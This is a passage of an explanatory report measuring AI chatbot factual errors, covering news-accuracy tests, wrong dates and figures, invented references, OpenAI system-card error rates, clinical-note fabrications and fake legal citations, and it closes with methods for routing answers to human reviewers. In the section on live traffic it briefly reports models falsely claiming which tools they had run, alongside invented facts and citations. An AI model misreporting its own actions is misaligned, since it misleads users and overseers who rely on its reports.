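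Assistants had more problems with fast-moving stories than with settled ones. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Yle's journalists noted that assistants often combined articles from different dates. This is especially risky for a death toll, because early reports with lower numbers stay online.

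The assistants almost never declined to answer. Across 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters added, there were 17 refusals.

The BBC had run a smaller study half a year earlier, so its own answers from the two rounds can be roughly compared. The share with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a drop too large to be chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. The two rounds are also not fully comparable because the BBC switched from paid to free versions of some assistants between them.

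The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The tested products are also out of date, since ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash. In its October 2025 press release, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure.

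### False stories in circulation

Two tests from August 2026 looked at claims that were false from the start. With such claims, the risk is that a search finds pages repeating them. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were spreading online. Several gave misinformation, sometimes even after Full Fact had published a correction that a chatbot with a search tool could have found. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports "dozens of major errors" in this trial, which isn't enough information to calculate an error rate.

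Chatbots did better in the other test, which Huo (2026) describes in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, built questions from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

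The two results may differ because reporters have often already debunked a well-known propaganda story, while a fake image from yesterday may have no correction online yet. Neither test was designed to check this explanation.

### The same questions every day

Full Fact has since started checking chatbots more regularly. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For the first report on this work, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they scored the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. These questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (balance and avoiding the spread of misinformation).

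Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, an earlier test by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, found this kind of error when a chatbot gave £7,500 as the amount above which political parties must declare a donation. The threshold had risen to £11,180 in November 2023.

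Several chatbots also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Open Data Institute (ODI) found this kind of error in Qwen3-32B, an open model, which told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. Such errors resemble outdated answers, except that the answer is correct for another place instead of an earlier time. A verifier that finds a page about England will support the answer.

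In a few cases, a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers to the same question over time. One model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Twenty-two questions are enough to show that these kinds of error occur in products people use, but far too few to give an error rate. Even if the questions were a random sample of similar ones, a chatbot that answered all 22 correctly could still have a true error rate as high as about 13%, because 0.87²² is about 5%. If it got two wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1% to 29%. A difference of one or two questions between chatbots therefore can't show which is better. Full Fact also chose its questions for their public importance, so even a much longer list chosen the same way would not show how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use.

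Asking daily doesn't solve this problem, because ten weeks of answers to 22 questions, or 1,540 answers per chatbot, still cover only 22 subjects. Repetition does reveal errors that come and go, as repeated samples do. If a wrong answer appears on 5% of days, independently each day, 70 days of testing have a 97% chance of catching it. Daily answers can also show how long a chatbot takes to pick up a new figure after a rule changes.

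A change in a model's answer from Sunday to Monday is harder to interpret than disagreement among samples drawn within a minute. The company may have updated the model, the search may have returned different pages, or the fact itself may have changed overnight, in which case both answers were right.

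## Tests on numbers, dates and references

Many of the errors in the news tests were single wrong figures, such as the old threshold for party donations. An answer can explain a rule correctly and still give the wrong amount or date, and the wrong figure usually looks as plausible as the right one.

### Right year, wrong day

Suppose a model has learned that a chemist was born in 1879, but not the exact date. All 365 dates fit the sentence, and 364 are wrong. A reader who doesn't know the date can't tell whether 14 March or 12 March is correct. The chemist's country is easier to get right, because fewer answers are plausible and other facts about the chemist's life help identify the right one.

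In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked open models when famous people were born and died. Gemma 4 31B got 50% of the dates right. When the researchers cut its answers to just the year, 83% were right, so a third of the answers had the right year but the wrong day or month. The same change raised accuracy from 38% to 75% for Ministral 3 3B and from 61% to 84% for Qwen3.5-9B.

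A year is less informative than a full date, so Ellinger and Groh also scored usefulness. A correct full date earns 1 point, a correct year earns 0.54, any wrong answer loses 1, and declining to answer earns 0. The 0.54 is ln(1,000)/ln(365,000), which measures how far a year narrows down a span of 1,000 years, or 365,000 days, compared with a full date. At 83% accuracy, answers that give only the year earn an average of 0.83 × 0.54 − 0.17 = 0.28 points. Full dates would have to be right 64% of the time to match that average.

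Repeated sampling can show which part of a date is in doubt. Ellinger and Groh drew 20 answers to each question and looked for the most precise value that at least 16 of them shared. If the answers name 20 different days in 1879, that value is 1879. Semantic entropy would be at its maximum because all 20 answers differ in meaning, even though the model gives the same year every time.

Ellinger and Groh then fine-tuned the models to answer at this level of precision. Ministral and Qwen scored higher on dates than they had when every date was cut to the year, but Gemma scored lower (0.16 compared with 0.30). The method relies on agreement, so a wrong year still passes if the model repeats it.

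### Error rates by type of fact

*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared four types of fact from Wikidata. The study asked two models about 500 facts of each type without supplying any documents. On the English questions, GPT-4o was wrong about 34.2% of dates and periods, 31.7% of relations between people or organizations, 16.5% of measurements and 12.8% of places. It refused fewer than 3% of the questions.

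Of the wrong answers, 34% confused one person or thing with a related one. Another 28% swapped dates, for example giving someone's date of death as their date of birth, and 24% had the right unit but a distorted value. The remaining 14% had no clear source.

Shen and colleagues also spread the facts equally over three groups of languages, so each English figure probably rests on about 170 questions and could be off by 5 to 7 points. The error rates for dates and relations are therefore too close to rank, but both were clearly harder for GPT-4o than measurements or places. The low error rate for measurements may partly reflect the marking. Shen and colleagues describe how they handled date formats and unit conversions, but not how close a measurement had to be to count as correct. If a mountain's height could be a metre off while a birthday had to be exact, the comparison would favour measurements.

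GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may do better. Nicolaysen (2026) reports results for 2026 models on *norregel*, a test on numbers in Norwegian law. Each question asks for an amount, a percentage, an age limit or a multiple of a standard benefit rate on a stated date. Claude Opus 5.5 got 47% of the 880 questions right. It was right on 71% of the percentages but only 33% of the amounts in kroner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63% of the percentages and 28% of the amounts. One likely reason is that percentages change less often than amounts. A guess is also more likely to hit a round percentage than a five-digit sum.

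Nicolaysen compared each wrong answer with the same rule's earlier and later values. Of the 465 wrong figures Opus 5.5 gave, 57 had been correct at an earlier date and 49 matched a later value. The other 359 appeared nowhere in the recorded history, though a few may be older than the records. A method that looks for outdated knowledge would therefore miss most of these errors.

### Judging a number without a source

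A checker with no source to consult can judge only whether a number is plausible. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) studied 234 corrections printed by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Of these, 79 concerned numbers: 29 wrong values with the right number of digits, 24 wrong dates, 15 numbers with too many or too few digits, and 11 wrong units or periods.

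The researchers planted similar errors, along with wrong names and other wrong words, in Nikkei articles and asked GPT-5.4 to mark them without any sources. It found 39% of the wrong words, and 79% of the words it marked were wrong, which gives an F1 score of 52%. It did relatively well on wrong units and wrong numbers of digits, probably because these errors often produce absurd results, such as a weight of 635 grams for the heaviest person on record. On 147 of Nikkei's real corrections, its F1 score was only 17%.

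Language models' own errors are rarely so obvious. Iwamoto and colleagues also sorted 620 false answers from two hallucination test sets, and at most one had a wrong unit or the wrong number of digits. Most of the wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones. But 375 of the answers came from a set whose makers deliberately induced the errors, so the pattern may differ in ordinary use.

### Matching a figure to its source

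A verifier that has found the right page still has to compare more than the number. Suppose an invented country, Norland, has 3.2 million adults, of whom 2 million are in the labour force. Its statistics office counts 103,600 unemployed people in 2023, or 5.18% of the labour force, and 128,000 in 2024, or 6.40%. A model then writes that unemployment was 5.2% in 2024, which is the rounded rate for 2023.

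The percentage is correct, but for the previous year. A search for the sentence will probably find the office's page, which names the country, the topic and the year 2024 and gives a figure that rounds to 5.2%. A verifier that relies on overlapping words could easily accept the claim. Other sentences based on the same page need other comparisons:

| Sentence | Verdict | What the verifier must compare |
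|---|---|---|
| Unemployment was 5.2% in 2023. | True | Rounding: 5.18% rounds to 5.2% |
| Unemployment was 5.2% in 2024. | False | Period: the 2024 rate was 6.4% |
| In 2023, 5.2% of adults were unemployed. | False | Denominator: 103,600 is 3.2% of all adults |
| The unemployment rate rose by 1.2% in 2024. | False | Unit: it rose by 1.2 percentage points, or 24% |

It is safer for a verifier to identify the country, measure, denominator and year first, then look up the value that fits them all and compare it with the claim. A verifier that searches for the number first may find it in the wrong row of the table. The swapped dates in FactNet carry the same risk, because a page about a person usually contains both the dates of birth and death.

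### Tests with altered numbers

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested whether models notice that a number no longer matches the evidence. They took claims that professional fact-checkers had rated, changed the numbers in six ways, and gave the models each claim with its evidence. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), they ran a similar test on newer models and trained small models to do better.

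The first row of the table shows how often each model accepted true claims that the researchers had not changed. The other rows show how often it rejected true claims after the researchers changed the number in them.

| Change to the number | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (claim accepted) | 76% | 78% | 86% | 93% |
| Different value, written in words | 86% | 86% | 70% | 96% |
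| Different value after "about" | 94% | 93% | 85% | 96% |
| Range that excludes the true value | 92% | 93% | 82% | 96% |
| Random digits | 89% | 90% | 87% | 100% |
| Percentage made negative | 33% | 39% | 27% | 98% |
| Digits replaced with # signs | 20% | 17% | 9% | 100% |

The abstract of *NumPert* reports accuracy drops of up to 62% for leading models, but drops that large occur only when digits are hidden. A claim with a hidden number is incomplete rather than false, and a model that accepts it may be treating the signs that replace the digits as a placeholder. Hidden and negative numbers also lower GPT-5.4 Pro's average to 74%. On the four changes that look more like real mistakes, GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 86% to 93% of the altered claims, about the same as GPT-5.

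GPT-5.4 Pro accepted between one in fourteen and one in seven of these wrong numbers, even when given the evidence. It also rejected 22% of the unaltered true claims. Some of those rejections may be reasonable, because the researchers had removed the fact-checkers' summaries and the remaining evidence may not settle every claim. But at these rates, if one claim in twenty had a wrong number, fewer than one in five of the claims the model rejected would have one.

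Altered numbers are harder to judge when they are close to the original. The untrained Qwen3-8B was right about 88% of claims whose new number was within 10% of the original, and 97% of claims whose new number differed from it by more than 100%. Training on altered claims raised these figures to 95% and nearly 100%.

But the training taught a narrower skill than the results in the table suggest. Aarnes and Setty also tested the models on VitaminC, where the claim stays the same and a number in the evidence changes. The trained model got 78% right and the untrained one 91%. In one case, the trained model accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim of more than $25 million. It seems to have learned to check whether two numbers are close, not whether one is larger. When they trained a model on both kinds of change, it reached 98% on both tests.

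### Showing which figures match a database

A program can compare two numbers without a language model to judge them. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) presents a display system based on this idea. Solatorio works at the World Bank, which publishes many of the statistics that people ask chatbots about.

The system retrieves records from a database. Each record has an identifier, an indicator (such as economic growth), a country, a year, a value and a unit. The model then writes its answer and puts a tag around each number to show which record it came from. The display software compares each tagged number with its record and adds a "verified" mark if they match. If they don't match, the software can show a warning next to the number. Untagged numbers get no mark. Only the software can add the mark, so a tick or the word "verified" written by the model doesn't count as one.

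The developer chooses what counts as a match. The rule may require exact equality, or it may allow rounding, equivalent forms such as "K" for thousand, or a margin of error when the sentence contains a word like "about". In one demonstration, the record for Philippine growth in 2024 was 5.69201612823412% and the model wrote 5.69%. The exact rule produced a warning, although most readers would call the answer correct.

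A loose rule can instead accept wrong numbers. The formal rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them, so a displayed 6.4% would match a record of 5.7% when rounding to the nearest whole number. Solatorio gives "6%" for an official 5.7% as an example of a harmful small error, but one of the permitted rules would mark it as verified.

Solatorio proves that every marked number matches some record under the chosen rule. The match covers the value and the unit, but not the year or country in the surrounding sentence. If a model wrote that Norland's unemployment was 5.2% in 2024 and tagged the record for 2023, the number would pass a rounding rule and be marked. Readers could find the mistake by opening the record's details. The software could also extract the year from the sentence and compare it with the record, but then the guarantee would depend on extracting it correctly.

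The system covers only numbers in a structured database. It does not yet cover figures calculated from them, such as ratios. It also relies on the model to tag its numbers. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models did this reasonably well but gives no rates.

### Invented and garbled references

A reference gives exact details of a work, including its title, authors, year, page numbers and often a DOI, which is a permanent identifier for a publication. An incorrect reference can be invented, meaning that the work does not exist, or garbled, meaning that the work is real but some of the details are wrong.

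In an early study, researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). A much larger study, GhostCite, covered 13 models, 40 research fields and 375,000 references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that GhostCite found rates of invented references from 14% to 95%, and that rates differed by up to 51 percentage points between fields.

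Models invent fewer references on well-studied topics. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* cites a test in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In another study, which tested four models, rates of invented references exceeded 80% for prompts about lower-income countries.

The same pattern holds for individual papers. When GPT-4o suggested 274,000 references for 10,000 papers, only 40% to 50% of the suggestions existed, and about 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a paper's citation count. Kalai and Vempala argued that titles appear in too many places for the singleton rate to explain invented references, but their argument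 fits famous papers better than obscure ones.

Most of these rates come from older models, but newer models may not have solved the problem of invented names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages they mentioned. The best model in the original 2024 study already had a rate of 3.6%. The new test did not include the largest 2026 models.

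In garbled references, the title is usually the most accurate part, while volume numbers, page numbers and DOIs are often wrong. In one medical study, only 16% to 20% of the references to real papers had the right DOI. But *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which collected about 12,000 references on computer science topics from each of several models, found that authors' names were the least accurate part.

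Sampling again may not expose an invented title. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a case where ChatGPT, asked a second time, repeated its made-up titles with different years and identifiers. A detector that compared only titles would have found no difference between the two answers.

### What a lookup can catch

A program can search for a reference in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and compare each detail with the record. If no record matches, the reference is probably invented, although the registry may lack some old reports and local publications. The program has to check the whole reference because invented references often combine real authors with a false title, and a search by author alone would still find a record. Checking DOIs alone would wrongly reject at least 80% of the real papers in the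 medical study. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found invented references in published papers, and full lookups could catch many of them.

A lookup can show that a work exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. Aljamaan and colleagues (2024) gave ten medical prompts to six chatbots and examined the 500 references that five of them produced. The title was wrong in 34% of the references, and 62% were not relevant to the prompt, so at least 28% had a correct title but were off topic. Elicit and SciSpace, which are designed to find research papers, made very few errors of either kind.

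In the *HalluHard* results on research questions, described earlier, even a perfect lookup would have caught at most about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's faulty claims and an eighth of GPT-5.2's when the models could search the web. Without search, the limit for Opus was nearly half, because more of its references were invented. To find the remaining errors, a person or a verifier has to open each source and compare it with the claim.

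## Errors observed in deployed systems

Most of the tests described so far used questions that researchers chose because they are hard for models. How often people encounter errors in ordinary use depends on what they ask, which outsiders can rarely see. OpenAI can sample its users' conversations and has published some error rates in its system cards, the safety documents that come with its new models.

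### Error rates on ChatGPT-like prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the company's models answered prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing turned on. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. Because the models wrote these answers for the test, the results estimate the errors users would see rather than count the errors users received.

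The first three columns of figures come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in the card. The last column is calculated from them. GPT-5 main is the fast version of the model, and GPT-5 thinking reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
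| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 112 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 101 |

The first column counts claims with any error, while the second counts answers with a major error. GPT-5 thinking made about 34 wrong claims per 100 answers, and 4.8% of its answers had a major error. Most of its errors were therefore minor, unless those few answers contained several major errors each. If its errors were independent, about 29% of its answers would contain at least one error, major or minor, compared with the 4.8% that had a major one.

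Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported even lower error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With browsing, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events.

### Why question tests give much higher rates

The GPT-5 card also has results for SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier. Without web access, GPT-5 thinking answered 40% of the questions wrongly, almost nine times its rate of wrong claims on ChatGPT-like prompts. GPT-4o answered 52% wrongly, four times its rate on the ChatGPT-like prompts.

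One reason is that SimpleQA's questions are hard, while many of the things people ask a chatbot are not. Web access also helps, as it did in the search tests described earlier. The error rate also depends on whether answers or individual claims are counted. A SimpleQA answer consists of one difficult fact, so if the model gets that fact wrong, the whole answer is wrong. If a user asks for the same fact in conversation, the model may add six easy statements that are all true, so only one claim in seven is false.

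OpenAI did not measure how much each of these contributes, but it tested its models with and without browsing on requests for biographies and other long factual answers. GPT-5 thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 in both settings, so better use of the web cannot explain all of that improvement.

Tests in professional fields show a similar gap. In a September 2026 study, chatbots failed 57% of the financial questions, whereas OpenAI's figure for finance and tax was below 1%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article reporting hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. OpenAI's figure for law was also below 1%. The figures in each pair can differ without contradicting each other because they cover different systems and questions and use different units of counting.

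The same caution applies to news, where the journalists in the EBU and BBC study found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers. With eight claims per answer, an error rate of 1% per claim could affect up to 8% of answers. That is still below 20%, and the remaining difference could come from the older free models in that study, the choice of questions or the strictness of the graders.

### How reliable the grader is

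OpenAI checked its grader by having people judge claims the grader had extracted. The people and the grader agreed on 75% of the claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

That is some reassurance, but disagreement on 25% of claims is large relative to a measured error rate of 4.5%. The card does not report what mix of claims was checked, but if it was typical, the true error rate could be well above or below the reported one. People also judged only the claims that the grader extracted, so this check could not reveal errors in statements the grader skipped.

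The later figure of less than 1% could understate the true error rate by more than it could overstate it. The grader flagged so few claims that it cannot have raised many false alarms, but it may have missed errors, particularly if it makes the same factual mistakes as the model it was grading or retrieved the same inaccurate web page.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the error rates themselves, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient is usually so for every model. GPT-5 thinking had 65% fewer wrong claims than o3 and 78% fewer answers with a major error. Grading mistakes would have to favour GPT-5 thinking heavily to produce differences that large.

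At error rates this low, most flags from a detector like the one in the opening example would fall on true claims.

### Conversations that users had flagged

In 2026 OpenAI turned to harder prompts. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports factual errors only on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing one. The next card, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), uses three sets of prompts: a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, prompts flagged by users, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that none of the three shows how common errors are in ordinary use. The Instant card also counts answers with any factual error, not just a major one, so its rates per answer are not comparable with those from 2025.

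The test includes a flagged conversation only if a model made an error and a user noticed and reported it. Requiring an error makes the set much harder than ordinary use, and relying on user reports leaves out the errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones users most need a detector to catch.

Selecting prompts that users flagged for errors can also favour new models. Suppose two models each get 5 of the same 100 prompts wrong, but share only one of those errors. If users flag all five of the first model's errors and both models are then tested on those five prompts, the first model may fail all five and the second only one, even though they are equally accurate on the full set. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects any new model to have a small advantage of this kind. The size of the advantage depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from the model used for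 comparison.

A model's error rate can change by very different amounts per claim and per answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per answer. Taken literally, the 23% figure means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since a higher share would put GPT-5.5 above 100%. OpenAI may instead have meant that wrong claims became 23% less common.

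To illustrate that second reading with invented numbers, suppose an old model makes 10 claims per answer and gets 10% of them wrong, while a new one makes 13 and gets 7.7% wrong. If the errors are independent, 65% of each model's answers contain an error. Both models average one wrong claim per answer, but the new one averages 12 correct claims instead of 9. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the reader wanted the extra information.

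Later cards use the same sets. The card for the first version of GPT-5.6 adds a measure of whether a model repeats the exact error a user flagged. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones much less often. The new measure is especially prone to the selection effect, because there is no particular reason to expect a different model to make the same mistake.

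OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that an updated version of Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had error rates over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets. Sol's similar reductions on three differently chosen sets are better evidence of real progress than a gain on flagged conversations alone.

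OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, which followed in September, made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations, with the clearest gains at the fastest settings. It adds that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in production. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), complained that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

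### Estimates from real conversations

OpenAI also uses its traffic for what it calls deployment simulation. The company takes the start of a real conversation, removes identifying details and has a new model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answer for several kinds of bad behaviour, including fabricating facts.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of fabricated facts as very low, and adds that the judging model is less precise on this category than on others. OpenAI tested the simulation by comparing GPT-5.5's simulated answers with its real ones. The median discrepancy across categories of behaviour was a factor of 1.5, so the simulation might estimate a true rate of 10 in 100,000 as 15 or about 7.

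This is not a rate of factual errors, because the judging model works from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It can detect a reference that the reasoning shows to be made up, but it is unlikely to detect a wrong date that the reasoning treats as true. The same limit applies to the deception rate in the GPT-5.2 card, which was 1.6% in a large sample of live traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI counted invented facts and citations as deception, along with false claims about which tools the model had run.

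Removing personal details can create apparent errors. The simulation for GPT-5.5 suggested a rise in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspects that some of these cases were false alarms caused by this removal.

### Invented details in clinical notes

The same problem affected a study of hospital records. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to summarise doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. The prompt told the model not to add anything that wasn't in the note. Two doctors in training then compared every summary with its note.

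Of the GPT-4 summaries, 42% contained invented information, 10% contained contradictions or other inaccuracies, and 47% omitted relevant information. Only 33% had no errors. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but the kinds of error are informative.

Of the 48 invented details, 15 filled a gap where the researchers had removed identifying information. A hospital that ran the model on complete notes would not see these errors. Another 27 concerned what the patient should do next, such as attend a follow-up appointment with a specialist the note never mentioned, or when to return to the emergency department. Discharge summaries normally include such instructions, so an invented one looks normal. Some may be true even though they are not in the note, because a doctor can give advice without writing it down.

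A senior doctor rated the potential harm of each error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57 for all errors and 0.42 for invented details. But the most dangerous error was an invented detail. Where text had been redacted, GPT-4 wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine.

A larger study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), reports a rate that looks far lower. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences in notes that language models had written and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them, or about 191. They judged 44% of those to be significant, which is about one significant hallucination per 155 sentences.

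The 42% and 1.47% rates differ mostly because one study counted summaries and the other counted sentences. If hallucinations occur independently at 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one. GPT-4's summaries had a median length of 235 words, or perhaps 15 sentences. On that assumption, 48 invented details in 100 summaries come to about 3% of sentences, or 2% without those caused by redaction.

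The two studies' findings seem to differ more on harm, but they are hard to compare because one study used a scale from 0 to 7 and the other divided errors into significant and insignificant. The ratings in the San Francisco study also came from a single doctor. Serious fabrications were a small share of the text in both studies, so a doctor checking a note has to read many correct sentences for each one that contains a serious fabrication.

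### False citations in court

In June 2023, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* after lawyers relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer, collects similar court decisions from around the world in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. Its entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases. A search for any one of them in a legal database would have exposed the problem.

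The collection contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had grown to 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data and analysed a download of the database.

Of the American entries, 885 involve people without a lawyer and 587 involve lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. They span ordinary areas of law, most often contract disputes (135).

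False citations are by far the most common error in these decisions. The database separates fabricated cases, which do not exist, from misrepresented ones, which are real but do not support what the filing says about them. In one British immigration case from November 2025, Charlotin lists one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones. As in the controlled citation studies, a lookup would have caught only the fabricated one. UNC Law Library reports that one American state has changed its court rules to require verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited".

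These checks are still necessary when lawyers use specialist tools. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a product from the legal publisher Westlaw, and the appeals court warned that even tools from trusted providers carry a risk of errors. Vaquill counted roughly 30 to 40 American entries for lawyers that name a product made for legal work.

Some lawyers also failed to correct an error after finding it. A Colorado lawyer discovered the false citations before his hearing, did not tell the court and blamed an intern. In an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the invented cases but left the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. The resulting payments totaled $110,204, the largest for any American lawyer in the database, compared with a median of $3,000. A correction has to cover both the false reference and the claim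 attached to it, because removing the reference does not make the claim true.

### Why case counts do not give an error rate

Charlotin's database includes only decisions in which a court discusses the use of AI more than in passing. In most of them, the court finds or implies that somebody relied on hallucinated material. The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that no court wrote about. The number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI is also unknown, so the share that contain false citations cannot be calculated.

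The database does not show what share of AI-assisted filings are faulty, and the possible range is wide. If American lawyers had made a million such filings by October 2026, that year's 361 entries would be 0.04% of them. If they had made 100,000, the share would be 0.4%. If courts also wrote about only one faulty filing in ten, the true rate would be 4%.

The rise from year to year is just as hard to interpret. More lawyers may be using AI, or judges and opposing lawyers may have learned to check citations. People may also be reporting more cases to Charlotin, who invites submissions. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which analyzed the American entries, cautions that its sample was not comprehensive and was out of date almost immediately because new cases kept appearing during the analysis.

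The database also cannot show which chatbot is safest. It lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 entries for American lawyers. About 57 entries name ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 name Claude, but ChatGPT would have the most entries even with a lower error rate if enough lawyers used it.

Courts probably expose more of these errors than most workplaces do, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation, judges may do the same, and decisions are usually public. Consulting reports have no opposing party with a reason to check them. In June 2026, hallucinations came to light in a report by the accounting firm KPMG, but there is no record of how many such reports contain errors that readers never found.

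## Methods for deciding which answers a person should check

Most organizations have far more model answers than people can check, so they have to choose which ones a person should review. The probability that an answer is wrong is only one factor in that choice.

### When a check is worth its cost

A review is worth doing when

p × r × h > c

A person should review an answer when p × r × h > c, where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, r is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, h is the harm the error would do, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose an answer has a 4% chance of being wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, an error does $500 of harm, and a review costs $10. The expected saving is 0.04 × 0.8 × $500 = $16, which is more than the $10 cost, so a person should review the answer.

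Dividing c by r × h gives the lowest chance of error that justifies a review, here 10/400, or 2.5%. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the cutoff rises to 4%. If instead an error does $5,000 of harm, the cutoff falls to 0.25%. r has to come from experiments on reviewers, because people miss errors too.

Reviewers can also change right answers into wrong ones. If they do this to 1% of right answers, and each new error also costs $500, the expected saving per review falls by $4.80, from $16 to $11.20.

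The rule works only if p matches the actual error rate, so a detector that only ranks answers correctly is not enough. If answers that score 4% are wrong only 2% of the time, each review costs $10 but saves an average of $8.

Selective answering is a simpler policy that uses only p. The system releases an answer if its score passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains or asks a person. Learning to defer also considers the person's ability. The system trains on records of how often the model and the person are right on each kind of question, and learns to send the person the questions they are likely to answer better than the model.

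Selective answering and learning to defer can make opposite choices. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions about obscure rivers and 90% of questions about tax, while the reviewer is right on 50% and 98%. Selective answering escalates the river questions because the model is less sure of them. Learning to defer escalates the tax questions, where the reviewer is more accurate than the model. Both ideas are older than today's chatbots, since *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work on selective classification from 2010 and on learning to defer from 2018.

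### Routing by score and routing by category

A category rule requires a person to check every claim of a certain kind, whatever score a detector gives it. One American state changed its court rules to require lawyers to verify every authority they cite. A hospital could adopt a similar rule for doses, and a newsroom for figures.

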